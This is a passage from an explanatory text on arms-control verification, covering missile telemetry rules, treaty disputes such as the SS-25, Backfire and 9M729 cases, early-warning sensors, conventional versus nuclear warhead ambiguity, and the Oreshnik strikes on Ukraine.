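A lighter payload also increases range. A stage adds speed equal to its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass over its final mass. With an exhaust speed of 2.8 kilometres per second, the stage in the example adds 3.5 kilometres per second as its mass falls from 14 tonnes to 4. With half the payload, its mass falls from 13 tonnes to 3, and it adds 4.1 kilometres per second. If the missile had a range of 5,500 kilometres with the full payload, halving the payload would increase its range to about 7,500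 kilometres, even without counting the extra speed from the first stage. A missile tested with a heavy dummy payload can therefore fall short of its maximum range, and one tested with a light payload can fly farther than it could carry a real warhead.

Missiles with several warheads usually carry them on a small powered platform that changes course between releases. The platform's accelerations appear in the telemetry, and radar can detect the objects separating. Analysts also look for simulated releases, in which the platform manoeuvres as if to release a warhead but releases nothing, because these can show that it can carry more warheads than it dropped.

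As with the Minuteman III, a country may deploy a missile with fewer warheads than it has tested on it. *Verification Technologies* (1990), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, expected START I to allow this for some missiles and warned that a country might quickly add the remaining warheads if it abandoned the treaty.

### Encryption and the exchange of telemetry

A state can encrypt its telemetry to keep foreign listeners from reading it. The 1972 SALT I agreement on offensive weapons banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but did not mention telemetry. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (Humphrey, 1980) reports that the Soviet Union began encrypting on a large scale in 1974. The United States later also lost its listening posts in Iran. Gordon Humphrey was a US senator who opposed SALT II, so his account is partisan.

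In a passage of SALT II that Bernard quotes, the parties agreed that each could encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification of the treaty. They did not list the measurements that verification required. A party that complained about encryption would have had to say which channels it needed, which might have revealed what it could read in the others.

Humphrey cited press reports that the Soviet Union had encrypted more than 70% of the telemetry from a test of a new submarine missile in January 1980, and called this a violation. The percentage alone does not prove a violation, because the rest of the telemetry might have contained everything needed to check the treaty's limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) was sceptical of most American accusations, but agreed that the Soviet Union was trying to exploit ambiguities in the rules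 on encryption. It also noted that Moscow had offered to resolve the issue.

START I needed better data because it limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed ballistic missiles to 3,600 tonnes, according to the treaty text published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor. Its negotiators replaced the general standard with detailed rules, explained in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. Within 50 days of a flight test, a party had to hand over tapes of all the telemetry that the missile had broadcast. It also had to explain the data's format and provide the conversion factors for acceleration, stage separation and warhead releases. Brandwein's analysts had lacked both the format and the conversion factors. A separate acceleration profile helped the other side estimate throw-weight and count releases.

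The exceptions were narrow. A party could encrypt some telemetry from tests of retired missile types, and from up to two tests a year of one existing type, but never data on the missile's stages or its warhead-releasing platform. It had to broadcast data instead of recording them on board, unless the missile was the old American Minuteman II or hot gas around a re-entering warhead was blocking radio signals. Where possible, the warhead had to broadcast before and after this blackout so that the other side could check that the tapes were authentic. Russia also supplied the machines for playing its tapes, and three of these machines are now in an American museum, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*.

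New START dropped the limit on throw-weight and allowed new types of missile. The State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) concluded that neither side needed telemetry to verify the treaty. The parties still agreed to exchange recordings from up to five launches a year to show openness. For 2011 they agreed on one launch each, according to the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012). Each party chose which of its own launches to share, so it could withhold any test it wanted to keep private.

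The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) listed this telemetry exchange among the obligations that Russia had stopped meeting after it suspended its participation in the treaty. Neither side has been required to share telemetry since the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Whether the SS-25 was a new missile

SALT II let each side test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. According to the press article *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, negotiators agreed to count a missile as new, rather than as an improved old type, if it differed from an existing type by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight.

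The Soviet Union declared the multiple-warhead SS-24 as its new type. It also developed the SS-25, whose canisters American inspectors later checked for neutrons, and called it a modernised version of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The United States said the SS-25 was a second new type and therefore a violation.

Throw-weight became a central point in the dispute. Another press article, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, reported that the Reagan administration believed the SS-13 had only half the throw-weight of the SS-25. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13. Gertz (1986), reporting on a later American study, wrote that the SS-25 carried 50% more warhead weight than the SS-13. The administration's figure would make the SS-25's throw-weight 100% greater, but the two accounts may describe different quantities, because throw-weight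 includes more than the warheads.

Humphrey had already pointed out a weakness in the 5% rule, which was that American estimates of Soviet missile volume were reportedly uncertain by about 10%. His comparison was loose, because the rule did not limit volume directly, and a missile 5% larger in both length and diameter has about 16% more volume. But his point holds for any quantity that analysts know only to within 10%. If they overestimate one missile by 10% and underestimate an identical one by 10%, the first will appear 22% larger than the second. The problem is smaller when both estimates come from the same method and err in the same direction, because the errors partly cancel.

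Measurement errors of this size could not have made the Soviet claim true. To satisfy the rule, the SS-13's throw-weight had to be at least 95% of the SS-25's. By the administration's figures, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have had to be about 1.9 times the American estimate, and by Gertz's figure about 1.4 times. The estimate for the SS-13 could have been off by much more than the usual error, because analysts had to make it for an old missile without Soviet data. The American case looks strong, but neither government published measurements that would let outsiders check it.

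The two sides never agreed on whether the deployment violated SALT II. The US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*, and a Soviet spokesman denied any breach. The Federation of American Scientists had listed the missile, along with encryption, as a case of Moscow exploiting a loophole. A rule with a numerical threshold needs agreed figures for both the old missile and the new one, and SALT II did not have them.

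The treaty's line between light and heavy missiles had the same flaw. A missile counted as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light missile already deployed, the Soviet SS-19. Humphrey complained that the parties had no agreed figures for the SS-19. He added that the United States had needed about two years after the missile's first flight test to estimate its size and throw-weight with confidence.

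### The Backfire bomber

Range is harder to define for an aircraft, because its engines run throughout the flight and it normally has to return to base. The Soviet Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was a medium-sized bomber suited to attacking Europe and ships at sea. The United States wanted to know whether it could also attack North America, in which case it might count as a heavy bomber under SALT II.

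*The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) reports that early Western analysis credited the Backfire with a maximum range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, or about 8,800 to 9,600 kilometres. A return trip from the north-western Soviet Union to the north-eastern United States would have been at least 11,000 kilometres, so these estimates suggest that a Backfire could have reached the United States on this route but could not have returned without refuelling. A Backfire based in eastern Siberia could have flown to Alaska and back, because the distance was much shorter.

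The distance also depended on the load. According to Croker's published figures, the Backfire weighed 114,790 pounds empty and could carry 150,110 pounds of fuel and a maximum payload of 22,075 pounds. The total exceeds its maximum take-off weight of 270,000 pounds by almost 17,000, so a Backfire carrying its maximum payload would have had to leave behind about a ninth of its fuel. Speed and altitude also affected the distance, because flying low and fast uses much more fuel.

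American officials argued that a Backfire could take off from a forward base, bomb the United States and land in a third country, according to *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a critical Heritage Foundation paper. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union insisted it was a medium bomber with too little range to count.

Refuelling in the air could have changed the answer. Western observers had seen a refuelling probe on the Backfire, but Washington gave its negotiators only estimates for flights without refuelling, because it wanted to keep its own large tanker fleet out of the talks. Croker reports that these estimates showed marginal intercontinental capability, and that the chief American negotiator then concluded from disagreements between the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that his case was weak.

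The public evidence on the Backfire bomber consisted mainly of photographs, estimates of its performance and the units that flew it. About half of the aircraft went to naval aviation and half to the Soviet long-range bomber force. This suggests that attacking ships and targets around the Soviet Union was an important role for the Backfire, but it reveals little about what the aircraft could do in a crisis. A better measurement of its range would not have settled whether SALT II should limit it, because the United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on whether to count one-way flights. Shortly before the 1979 summit that concluded the treaty, they left the Backfire outside its limits, and the Soviet Union made a separate statement about the aircraft.

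### Space launchers and long-range missiles

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can often be turned into a long-range missile, and vice versa. The Soviet Union first successfully tested its R-7 intercontinental missile on 21 August 1957 and used a modified R-7 to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, six weeks later. Bernard notes that a descendant of the same rocket was still carrying crews to the International Space Station in 2016.

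Space launches and long-range missile tests differ most clearly in their trajectories. A rocket bound for an orbit about 200 kilometres up has to be travelling at roughly 7.8 kilometres per second, and almost level, when its engines stop. A missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres needs only about 7.2 kilometres per second and is still climbing at 23 degrees. Both rise steeply at first, so an observer may have to watch the upper stages to tell them apart. After a successful launch, other countries can track the satellite in orbit, whereas a missile's payload falls back to Earth in well under an hour.

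Burn time is a weaker clue to whether a rocket is a missile or a space launcher. Missile designers often prefer short burns, which give an enemy less time to see the exhaust, while space launchers can use low-thrust upper stages that burn for many minutes. But a space launcher built from an old missile may have the same engines and burn for the same time.

Re-entry tests are more informative than satellite launches, which don't test whether a warhead can survive the intense heating on its way down. Capsules that carry people or equipment back from space also re-enter, but their shape slows them down high in the atmosphere. A warhead is usually slender and stays fast at much lower altitudes, and radar can measure its speed. If a country has launched satellites but never tested a re-entry vehicle, observers can reasonably infer that its rockets are powerful enough for a long-range missile,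 but they have much less reason to think that it has a working weapon.

Orbital launches also show how much a converted missile might carry. In the earlier example, removing one tonne from the stage's two-tonne payload added 0.6 kilometres per second, which is also the difference between orbital speed and the speed needed to travel 10,000 kilometres. If a rocket with that upper stage could put one tonne into orbit, it could therefore send about two tonnes 10,000 kilometres. This estimate is rough because it ignores the effect of the extra weight on the lower stages.

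SALT II allowed space launches and excluded their launch sites from its limits, but forbade the parties to convert these sites for intercontinental missiles. It also banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, including on missiles that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. Such a missile could look like a satellite launch early in its flight, so its trajectory would not reveal its purpose until late. New START's telemetry exchange could include launches of space rockets that used intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles or their first stages.

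### The 9M729 cruise missile

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range above 500 kilometres. Unlike a ballistic missile, a cruise missile flies under power for most of its journey, so observers cannot calculate its range from its speed at burnout. They have to see how far it flies or estimate how much fuel it holds. A short test is little evidence of the missile's maximum range, because the owner can load less fuel or end the flight early.

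The treaty allowed a party to test longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to deploy them only on ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a briefing in late 2018, Coats said American intelligence had concluded that Russia misused this exception. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either test could look permissible by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a missile with a banned range that could be fired from a vehicle.

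This inference is sound if both sets of flights happened as Coats described and used the same missile. The second condition is harder for an outsider to judge. Coats said that Russia was developing permitted cruise missiles at the same test site, probably expecting them to provide cover, so the long flights might have involved a missile meant for ships. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, thought that the 9M729 probably looked identical to the Kalibr, a cruise missile that Russia's navy fires from ships, according to The Moscow Times (2017). He estimated its range at about 2,000 kilometres.

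Russia at first did not acknowledge that the missile existed. After the United States published its name in late 2017, Russia confirmed the missile but said it could not reach the ranges the treaty banned. Coats said Russia never explained the flights from the fixed launcher and kept asking how the United States had detected the violation. A guilty state could use this evidence to hide its next test better, though an innocent one might also ask for it to answer the charge.

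The United States gave Russia details of the flights but did not publish its tracking data or the launch site locations. *The Moratorium That Was None*, an analysis that treats Russia as a violator, accepts that outsiders cannot confirm the American account of the tests from unclassified data. Russia admitted that the missile existed, but outsiders have to trust American intelligence about its range.

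A U.S. government compliance report also cited Russia's earlier complaints about the treaty and its secrecy about the missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. This adds little evidence, because states often keep permitted weapons secret too. Russia's failure to explain the long flights is better evidence, because Russia should have had a simple explanation if the flights had involved a naval missile.

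American analysts may have taken years to reach their conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that they might have disagreed about the missile's capability or that its early flights might have stayed below 500 kilometres.

In The Moscow Times article *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*, Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador, proposed that Russia support its claim by showing the missile to American experts, who would examine features such as the size of its fuel tanks. This would have been more useful than another short flight, because a tank too small for a 500-kilometre flight would be evidence that the missile could not fly that far. The experts would also have needed to know how efficient the engine was, and to be sure that the missile they were shown was the same as those in service.

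The dispute also affected launchers. Lewis noted that if the 9M729 used the same vehicles as Russia's permitted Iskander missiles, all of those vehicles might count as violations. Russia later made a similar argument about US launchers. In October 2021, after the INF Treaty had ended, the US Army flew its Precision Strike Missile beyond the missile's original design maximum of 499 kilometres. The missile is fired from HIMARS rocket launchers, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports Russia's view that the test would have brought every HIMARS launcher under the old treaty's ban.

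## What sensors can tell from a missile in flight

Analysts can spend months studying data from a flight test, but they have only minutes to assess a missile that may be on its way to a target. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly 10,000 kilometres, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. In that time, warning sensors can show where the missile came from and roughly where it is going, but they reveal little about its warhead.

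### From launch to predicted impact

Satellites give the earliest warning. American infrared satellites about 36,000 kilometres up detect the hot gas and particles in a missile's exhaust plume. They usually do so within about a minute of launch, once the missile has climbed above thick cloud. Operators quickly learn the launch point and the number of missiles, and repeated readings give the heading. The signal lasts only while the engines burn, about three minutes for a modern solid-fuelled intercontinental missile and often longer for a liquid-fuelled one.

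Once the engines stop, computers can project the missile's path to an impact area. The area is large at this stage because a small error in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point a long way. A missile with several warheads may also release them towards targets that are far apart.

Radar narrows the estimate by measuring the missile's distance, direction and speed, but it cannot detect anything below its horizon. A radar beside the target would first detect a missile on the most efficient 10,000-kilometre path when it was about 3,600 kilometres away, about 11 minutes before impact. Radars closer to the launch site detect it sooner, which is why the United States has one in Greenland. Radar can also show how many objects separate from the missile, though some may be decoys or debris. In the last minute or so of flight, air resistance slows light decoys more than heavy warheads,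 which helps operators tell them apart.

American operators check whether satellites and radar agree, because a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. In September 1983, Soviet satellites gave warning of five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. The missile count helped him judge whether an attack was plausible, but it gave no information about warheads.

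### Why a plume seldom identifies a warhead

A plume's brightness depends on the engine's thrust, the fuel and the altitude. It changes when one stage burns out and the next ignites, so each type of missile produces a characteristic brightness curve. Analysts can compare a new launch with curves from earlier flight tests, but they may not be able to identify the missile if it is new or if two types share the same lower stages.

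During the boost phase, the warhead only adds weight. A lighter payload lets the missile accelerate slightly faster, so careful measurements might reveal an unusual mass. But the owner can make a conventional payload or a block of concrete weigh the same as a nuclear warhead, and then the plume doesn't show which one the missile is carrying.

### Conventional warheads on Trident

In 2006 the Pentagon called for putting conventional warheads on some of the US Navy's Trident missiles, which had carried only nuclear ones. It wanted to be able to hit a target anywhere in the world within about an hour, a capability known as prompt global strike. *Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes possible targets, including a meeting of terrorist leaders and a small package of weapons of mass destruction held briefly in a neutral country. Bombers might take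 several hours to arrive. Some officials also hoped that conventional missiles could replace nuclear ones against part of the target list, and one industry analyst estimated that they could do so for 10% to 30% of it.

Under the Navy's Trident plan, each submarine on duty would have carried two conventional missiles alongside 22 nuclear ones. Both kinds would have used the same booster and could have flown the same path. Critics argued that another country could easily mistake a conventional missile in flight for a nuclear attack (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2010). Members of Congress shared this concern and refused to fund the plan. For the 2008 fiscal year, Congress replaced the Navy and Air Force programmes with a $100 million joint research programme.

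The critics were right that sensors could not tell the nuclear missiles from the conventional ones, but the danger of the plan is harder to judge. Each submarine would have carried 22 nuclear missiles and two conventional ones. The United States would have had far more occasion to fire the conventional ones, so the chance that any given launch was nuclear would have been much lower than 22 in 24. Russia would also have had reason to doubt that one or two missiles were an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. But a larger attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at radars or command centres. Russian officers would have had to judge American intentions within minutes, and Congress reasonably chose not to rely on that judgement for a weapon with such a narrow use.

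Acton (2020) argues in *Is It a Nuke?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that only the United States and Russia can launch a nuclear response before incoming weapons explode, so confusion while a missile is in flight could cause escalation only in a conflict involving one of them.

### Ways to mark a launch as conventional

The Air Force proposed keeping its conventional missiles far from nuclear bases, on mobile launchers or in partly buried silos on each coast. Vandenberg in California and Cape Canaveral in Florida were possible sites. Infrared satellites can locate a launch quickly, so an observer could have known early that a missile came from one of these sites. But the location would have indicated a conventional missile only if the United States kept nuclear missiles away from those sites, which the satellites could not confirm. Launch area would not have distinguished conventional from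 nuclear Trident missiles, because the same submarine would have carried both.

A different trajectory can help when it keeps the missile away from the observer's territory. A missile flying from California to North Korea would cross Russia's Far East, but a submarine could often fire from a position that kept its missile clear of Russia. Russia would then have less reason to fear the missile, whatever it carried. An unusually high or low path is weaker evidence, because a nuclear missile could fly it too. A low path might even cause more alarm, since it can shorten the flight and so suit a surprise attack.

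Advance notice of a launch gives observers a claim to check. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Observers can use satellites and radar to check whether a missile follows this plan, but not whether a statement about its warhead is true. Notice of an actual strike also risks alerting the target. Even if either country trusted the other with the information, having to give a day's notice would defeat the purpose of a weapon meant to hit a target before it moved.

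Inspectors could examine a conventional missile's warhead before a submarine sailed and seal the tube, so that on their next visit they could see whether anyone had replaced the warhead. This would not help during a crisis, however, because an observer who detected a launch at sea could not tell which tube the missile had come from. Inspections would work better at a separate coastal site where every missile was supposed to be conventional. Any missile launched from there would belong to a group that inspectors had checked, although the owner could still swap a warhead between visits.

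### Boost-glide weapons

After Congress refused to fund conventional Trident, the Air Force turned to a boost-glide weapon, which a rocket accelerates before it glides through the upper atmosphere. The planned Conventional Strike Missile would have launched on a lower path than a nuclear ballistic missile, then released a glider that could manoeuvre around other countries. Supporters hoped this path would identify the weapon as conventional, and *Conventional Prompt Global Strike* suggests it might have eased some of Congress's concerns.

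At first, though, observers would have detected only a rocket. The Air Force planned to use the Minotaur IV, whose first three stages came from the Peacekeeper, a retired nuclear missile that had carried ten warheads. The Minotaur's plume would probably have resembled a Peacekeeper's, and the glide would have begun only after the engines stopped.

The glide also makes the target harder to predict. The goal of an early Air Force study was a glider that could travel 3,000 nautical miles, or about 5,600 kilometres, to the side of its original path. Measurements at burnout give an approximate impact area for a ballistic missile, but after the same measurements such a glider could still reach targets in many countries, and it could change course later. A country that was not the target might have to treat itself as one until late in the flight.

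Radar would help less against a glider than against a ballistic missile, because gliders fly much lower. A radar beside the target would first detect a glider flying at an altitude of 50 kilometres when it was about 800 kilometres away. The HTV-2, an experimental American glider, had a planned speed of more than 13,000 miles per hour, or about 5.8 kilometres per second. At that speed it would cover the last 800 kilometres in a little over two minutes, so its planned flight of about 30 minutes would include a long stretch between rocket burnout and radar detection. Infrared satellites might track the glider during that stretch by the heat of its skin, but the skin would be much dimmer than a rocket plume. Radars along the route could cover only part of the stretch.

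Tests never demonstrated that the HTV-2 could complete such a flight. Operators lost its telemetry nine minutes after lift-off in the first test, in April 2010, and a second test failed in 2011. The Pentagon later concentrated on shorter-range gliders.

Supporters' case has also weakened since Russia put a nuclear-armed glider, Avangard, into service in 2019. Acton warns that China and Russia could develop longer-range gliders that carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. What a glide path suggests about the warhead now depends on who launched the weapon. The United States has no nuclear-armed gliders, so an observer who detected an American weapon gliding would have good reason to think it was conventional. The same path would suggest a nuclear warhead if the weapon were Russian and of intercontinental range. If the United States built a nuclear glider, gliding would no longer be reliable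 evidence that an American weapon was conventional.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets Norway usually launched there. Russian radar operators detected it climbing from the direction of waters where American submarines might patrol, and its early flight resembled that of a Trident missile.

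A single missile made little sense as an attack on Russia's nuclear forces. But Russian planners had considered that an attack might begin with one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, to disrupt their radars before other missiles arrived. The predicted impact point would then be misleading, because the warhead would explode before reaching it.

The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is used to communicate with commanders about a possible nuclear response. After several minutes, radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It reached an altitude of about 1,450 kilometres and landed near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch.

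Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but its notice gave a launch window of several weeks, and Russian officials did not pass it on to the radar crews. Better radar could have shortened the alarm, and a phone call to the radar station on the day of the launch might have prevented it.

Analysts still disagree about how serious the alarm was. Yeltsin's use of the briefcase does not show that he was close to ordering a launch, and he may have had political reasons to publicise it. The incident is still good evidence that advance notice of a launch fails if it never reaches the operators of the warning system. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data, but it never opened.

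### Oreshnik

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired an Oreshnik missile from its Kapustin Yar test range at a defence plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, about 800 kilometres away. *Oreshnik*, a profile by the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the missile as truck-launched, able to carry several warheads, and probably a modification of the RS-26, a discontinued Russian intercontinental missile. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but Russia said this one did not.

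Janes reports that the Pentagon had been briefing Ukraine for days about a possible attack. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reports that Russia also sent Washington an automatic notice 30 minutes before the launch, through the nuclear risk reduction centres that the two countries use to exchange such messages. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that no treaty required the notice, according to Firstpost's *Russia informed US before IRBM attack on Ukraine*. The 1988 agreement did not cover land-launched missiles of this range.

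Russia's advance notice of the Oreshnik launch helped Washington interpret it, but could not prove what the missile carried. The United States did not change its nuclear posture, according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*. That is weak evidence that American sensors had identified the warhead, because officials already had the notice and their own intelligence, and Ukraine was the expected target. After the strike, a Pentagon spokeswoman declined to specify the type of warhead.

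Ukraine at first mistakenly called the Oreshnik an intercontinental missile. According to SpaceWar, Ukraine was also testing the debris to identify the missile and its warhead. Some Western analysts think that Russia made the Oreshnik by removing a stage from the RS-26. If so, the mistake is understandable, because the two missiles could look alike until the Oreshnik's engines stopped, which would happen sooner than on the RS-26.

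Observers could learn more from the trajectory. Ukrainian military intelligence said the flight lasted 15 minutes, according to Michigan Public (2024). An 800-kilometre flight on the most efficient path would take about seven or eight, so Russia probably lofted the missile. By the simplified physics used for flight tests, a 15-minute flight implies a peak height of roughly 800 kilometres, and an object falling from that height reaches about 3.7 kilometres per second. This fits the speed of 13,000 kilometres per hour, or 3.6 kilometres per second, that FDD's Long War Journal (2026) reported.

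At 3.7 kilometres per second, the missile could have flown about 1,600 kilometres on the most efficient path. American estimates of its range are 3,500 to 5,470 kilometres, so they must rest on evidence other than this flight, perhaps earlier tests or the missile's relation to the RS-26.

The missile released six warheads, each of which split into six smaller pieces. Ukrainian officials said none contained explosives. The second split was good evidence that the payload was not nuclear, because a working nuclear warhead would not normally break into six pieces. But it happened late in the descent, too late to help anyone decide how to respond.

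Russia fired a second Oreshnik from Kapustin Yar at the Lviv region in western Ukraine on the night of 8–9 January 2026. Kyiv Post puts the distance at about 1,622 kilometres. Initial reports suggested that the warheads were again inert. The barrage also included 242 drones, 22 cruise missiles and 13 other ballistic missiles, so observers had to interpret the Oreshnik among many other weapons. *Russia’s Oreshnik Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine* (Newdick, 2026) reports that analysts disagreed about whether Russia had notified Washington.

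The third confirmed Oreshnik strike hit Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, on 24 May 2026. Investigators found metal and concrete blocks without explosives, and craters about three metres wide and two metres deep, according to Lrytas' *Ukrainos tyrėjai paviešino, ką rado „Orešnik“ smūgio vietoje* (2026). One analyst suggested from video footage that Russia had fired a second Oreshnik that night and that it came down in the Donetsk region, but this remains unconfirmed.

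On 12 June the Ukrainian Air Force warned that Russia might launch another Oreshnik missile that day (Orlova, 2026, *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns*). No confirmed strike followed, since the total number of uses was still three in September (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). Russia may have called off a launch, or the warning may have been wrong.

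All three confirmed Oreshnik missiles were launched from the Kapustin Yar test range with apparently inert payloads. This is only weak evidence that the next launch from there would be non-nuclear, because Russia could also launch a nuclear warhead from the site. Observers would lack even that evidence for a launch from eastern Belarus, where Russia deployed Oreshniks in December 2025, probably at a former airbase near Krichev.

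### Flight paths with and without cooperation

Suppose two states agree to launch conventional long-range missiles only from designated sites, let inspectors check the missiles there, and announce each launch with its planned impact area. Satellites could confirm the launch site and time within minutes, and radar could show whether the missile was heading for the announced area. A launch from elsewhere, a second missile or a turn towards the observer's territory would be a clear warning. If everything matched, the observer would have good reason to believe the missile was conventional, mainly because inspectors had checked the missiles at the launch site. The flight path would only show that the missile came from that site.

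Acton proposes a simpler form of cooperation for intercontinental weapons, in which China, Russia and the United States would agree not to acquire ambiguous ones. If they kept to the agreement and made every missile of a given type nuclear, identifying the type from its plume would also identify the warhead. They would still need to check that nobody had secretly given the missile a conventional role.

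Even without the launching country's cooperation, the flight path shows the launch point, the number of missiles, probably their type and, for ballistic missiles, an impact area that narrows as the flight continues. This can show a country that it is not the target, as it eventually did for Russia in 1995. If the missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, the path barely changes the odds that the warhead is nuclear. The observer has to rely on its earlier beliefs about the attacker's intentions and on any evidence it gathered while the missile was on the ground.

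## Signs of nuclear arming at bases and on vehicles

Before a launch, observers may have days or weeks to work out what a missile or aircraft carries, but they can rarely see the warhead because it is small and kept inside a bunker, a truck or the missile itself. Analysts therefore look for what usually accompanies nuclear warheads, such as fortified storage sites, guarded convoys and specially trained crews. These signs reflect how a state normally handles its nuclear weapons, so they become unreliable when the state changes its routine or keeps nuclear and conventional warheads together.

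### Bunkers, convoys and brigades

Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, hosts aircraft and missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia has renovated a site there where satellite images show partly buried bunkers inside three rings of fencing. Acton points out that Russia might be storing warheads at the site, or might only want to be able to bring them in quickly during a crisis. The bunkers are therefore good evidence that Russia has planned for nuclear weapons in Kaliningrad, but not that any are there today. Crews trained to handle nuclear warheads don't show that warheads are present either, because a state would also train them if it only planned to bring warheads in during a crisis.

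If analysts saw a missile unit meet a vehicle that carries nuclear warheads, they would have strong grounds to think that the unit was arming its missiles. But they would have to be watching at the right moment and then keep following the missile. Camouflage, decoys and gaps between satellite passes make this harder, and an observer who loses track of one launcher among several identical ones may have to start again.

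Observers can sometimes tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one by the vehicle that carries it. China's nuclear DF-21A travelled in a flat-topped canister on a tractor-trailer, while the conventional DF-21D had a long-nosed canister on a rigid-chassis truck. Satellites could see both differences. But in about 2015 or 2016, China introduced another nuclear version of the DF-21 whose design is not publicly known, so outsiders could not be sure that these differences still separated nuclear from conventional missiles.

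China has traditionally kept its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, so a missile's home base was a clue to whether it was nuclear. The clue is weaker once missiles leave their bases. START I confined the Soviet Union's mobile intercontinental missiles to deployment areas of 125,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 200 kilometres. If Chinese missiles travelled that far from base, those from brigades less than 400 kilometres apart could end up in the same area. In 2020 Acton found only one pair of brigades that might be that close. But Chinese missiles travel much farther for exercises, and a leaked Chinese military textbook from 2004 discusses moving conventional missiles between regions during a war.

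The United States does not separate its aircraft in this way, and Russia appears to separate few, if any, of its dual-use aircraft and missiles. Their peacetime practices still make confusion unlikely. Since 1968 the United States has had a policy of not flying nuclear weapons on combat aircraft outside a crisis or conflict, and in 2015 Russia said that it kept all its non-strategic nuclear weapons in central storage. An observer who sees an American bomber at such times can therefore be almost certain that it is carrying no nuclear weapons. In a war, the observer could be much less confident, even if the aircraft and flight path were the same.

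Intercepted communications might reveal an order to load nuclear weapons, but a state could mislead observers by giving conventional units the radios and guards that usually accompany nuclear ones.

### Acton's two errors

Acton calls an observer's uncertainty at this stage pre-launch warhead ambiguity. It can lead to a false positive, in which the observer takes a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, or to a false negative, in which the observer takes a nuclear weapon for a conventional one. He describes four ways in which these mistakes could make a conflict worse:

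| Mistake | What the observer misjudges | How the conflict could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The opponent's willingness to use nuclear weapons | The observer puts its own nuclear forces on alert, and the opponent sees this as unprovoked |
| False positive | The opponent's conventional strength | The observer leaves the missiles alone, suffers heavy losses from them and widens the war |
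| False negative | The opponent's willingness to use nuclear weapons | The observer misses a nuclear threat, and the opponent concludes that the observer has ignored it |
| False negative | The danger of attacking | The observer strikes or invades without knowing that nuclear weapons are there |

False positives can result from faulty intelligence, but also from caution. Leaders who cannot find out how a weapon is armed tend to assume it is nuclear, because overlooking a nuclear weapon would usually be worse than fearing one that isn't there. Acton considers recognized uncertainty less dangerous than a false positive or a false negative, since leaders who know how little the evidence shows are less likely to misread the opponent.

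In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near North Korea as a show of force. The bombers had already been converted to conventional use, but North Korea called one exercise a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". North Korea may have been exaggerating for effect, but unlike Russia under New START, it also had no right to inspect the modifications.

Acton argues that ambiguity before launch is probably more dangerous than ambiguity during a missile's flight. Ambiguity before launch can last for weeks, which gives leaders time for steps less drastic than a nuclear strike, and they are more likely to take those. It can also cause escalation in conflicts that involve neither the United States nor Russia. His history is better evidence that mistakes are common than that they are dangerous, because none has yet led to nuclear use. Acton thinks the probability may be impossible to estimate, and accepts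 that a false positive could sometimes make the observer more cautious.

States keep buying dual-use systems mainly because one missile is much cheaper to develop and maintain than two. The savings appear in a budget, but nobody can put a credible price on a slightly higher chance of nuclear war. Risk reduction also has few powerful supporters inside governments. Acton calls Congress's refusal to fund conventional Trident missiles a rare exception in the United States.

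### Cuba, 1962

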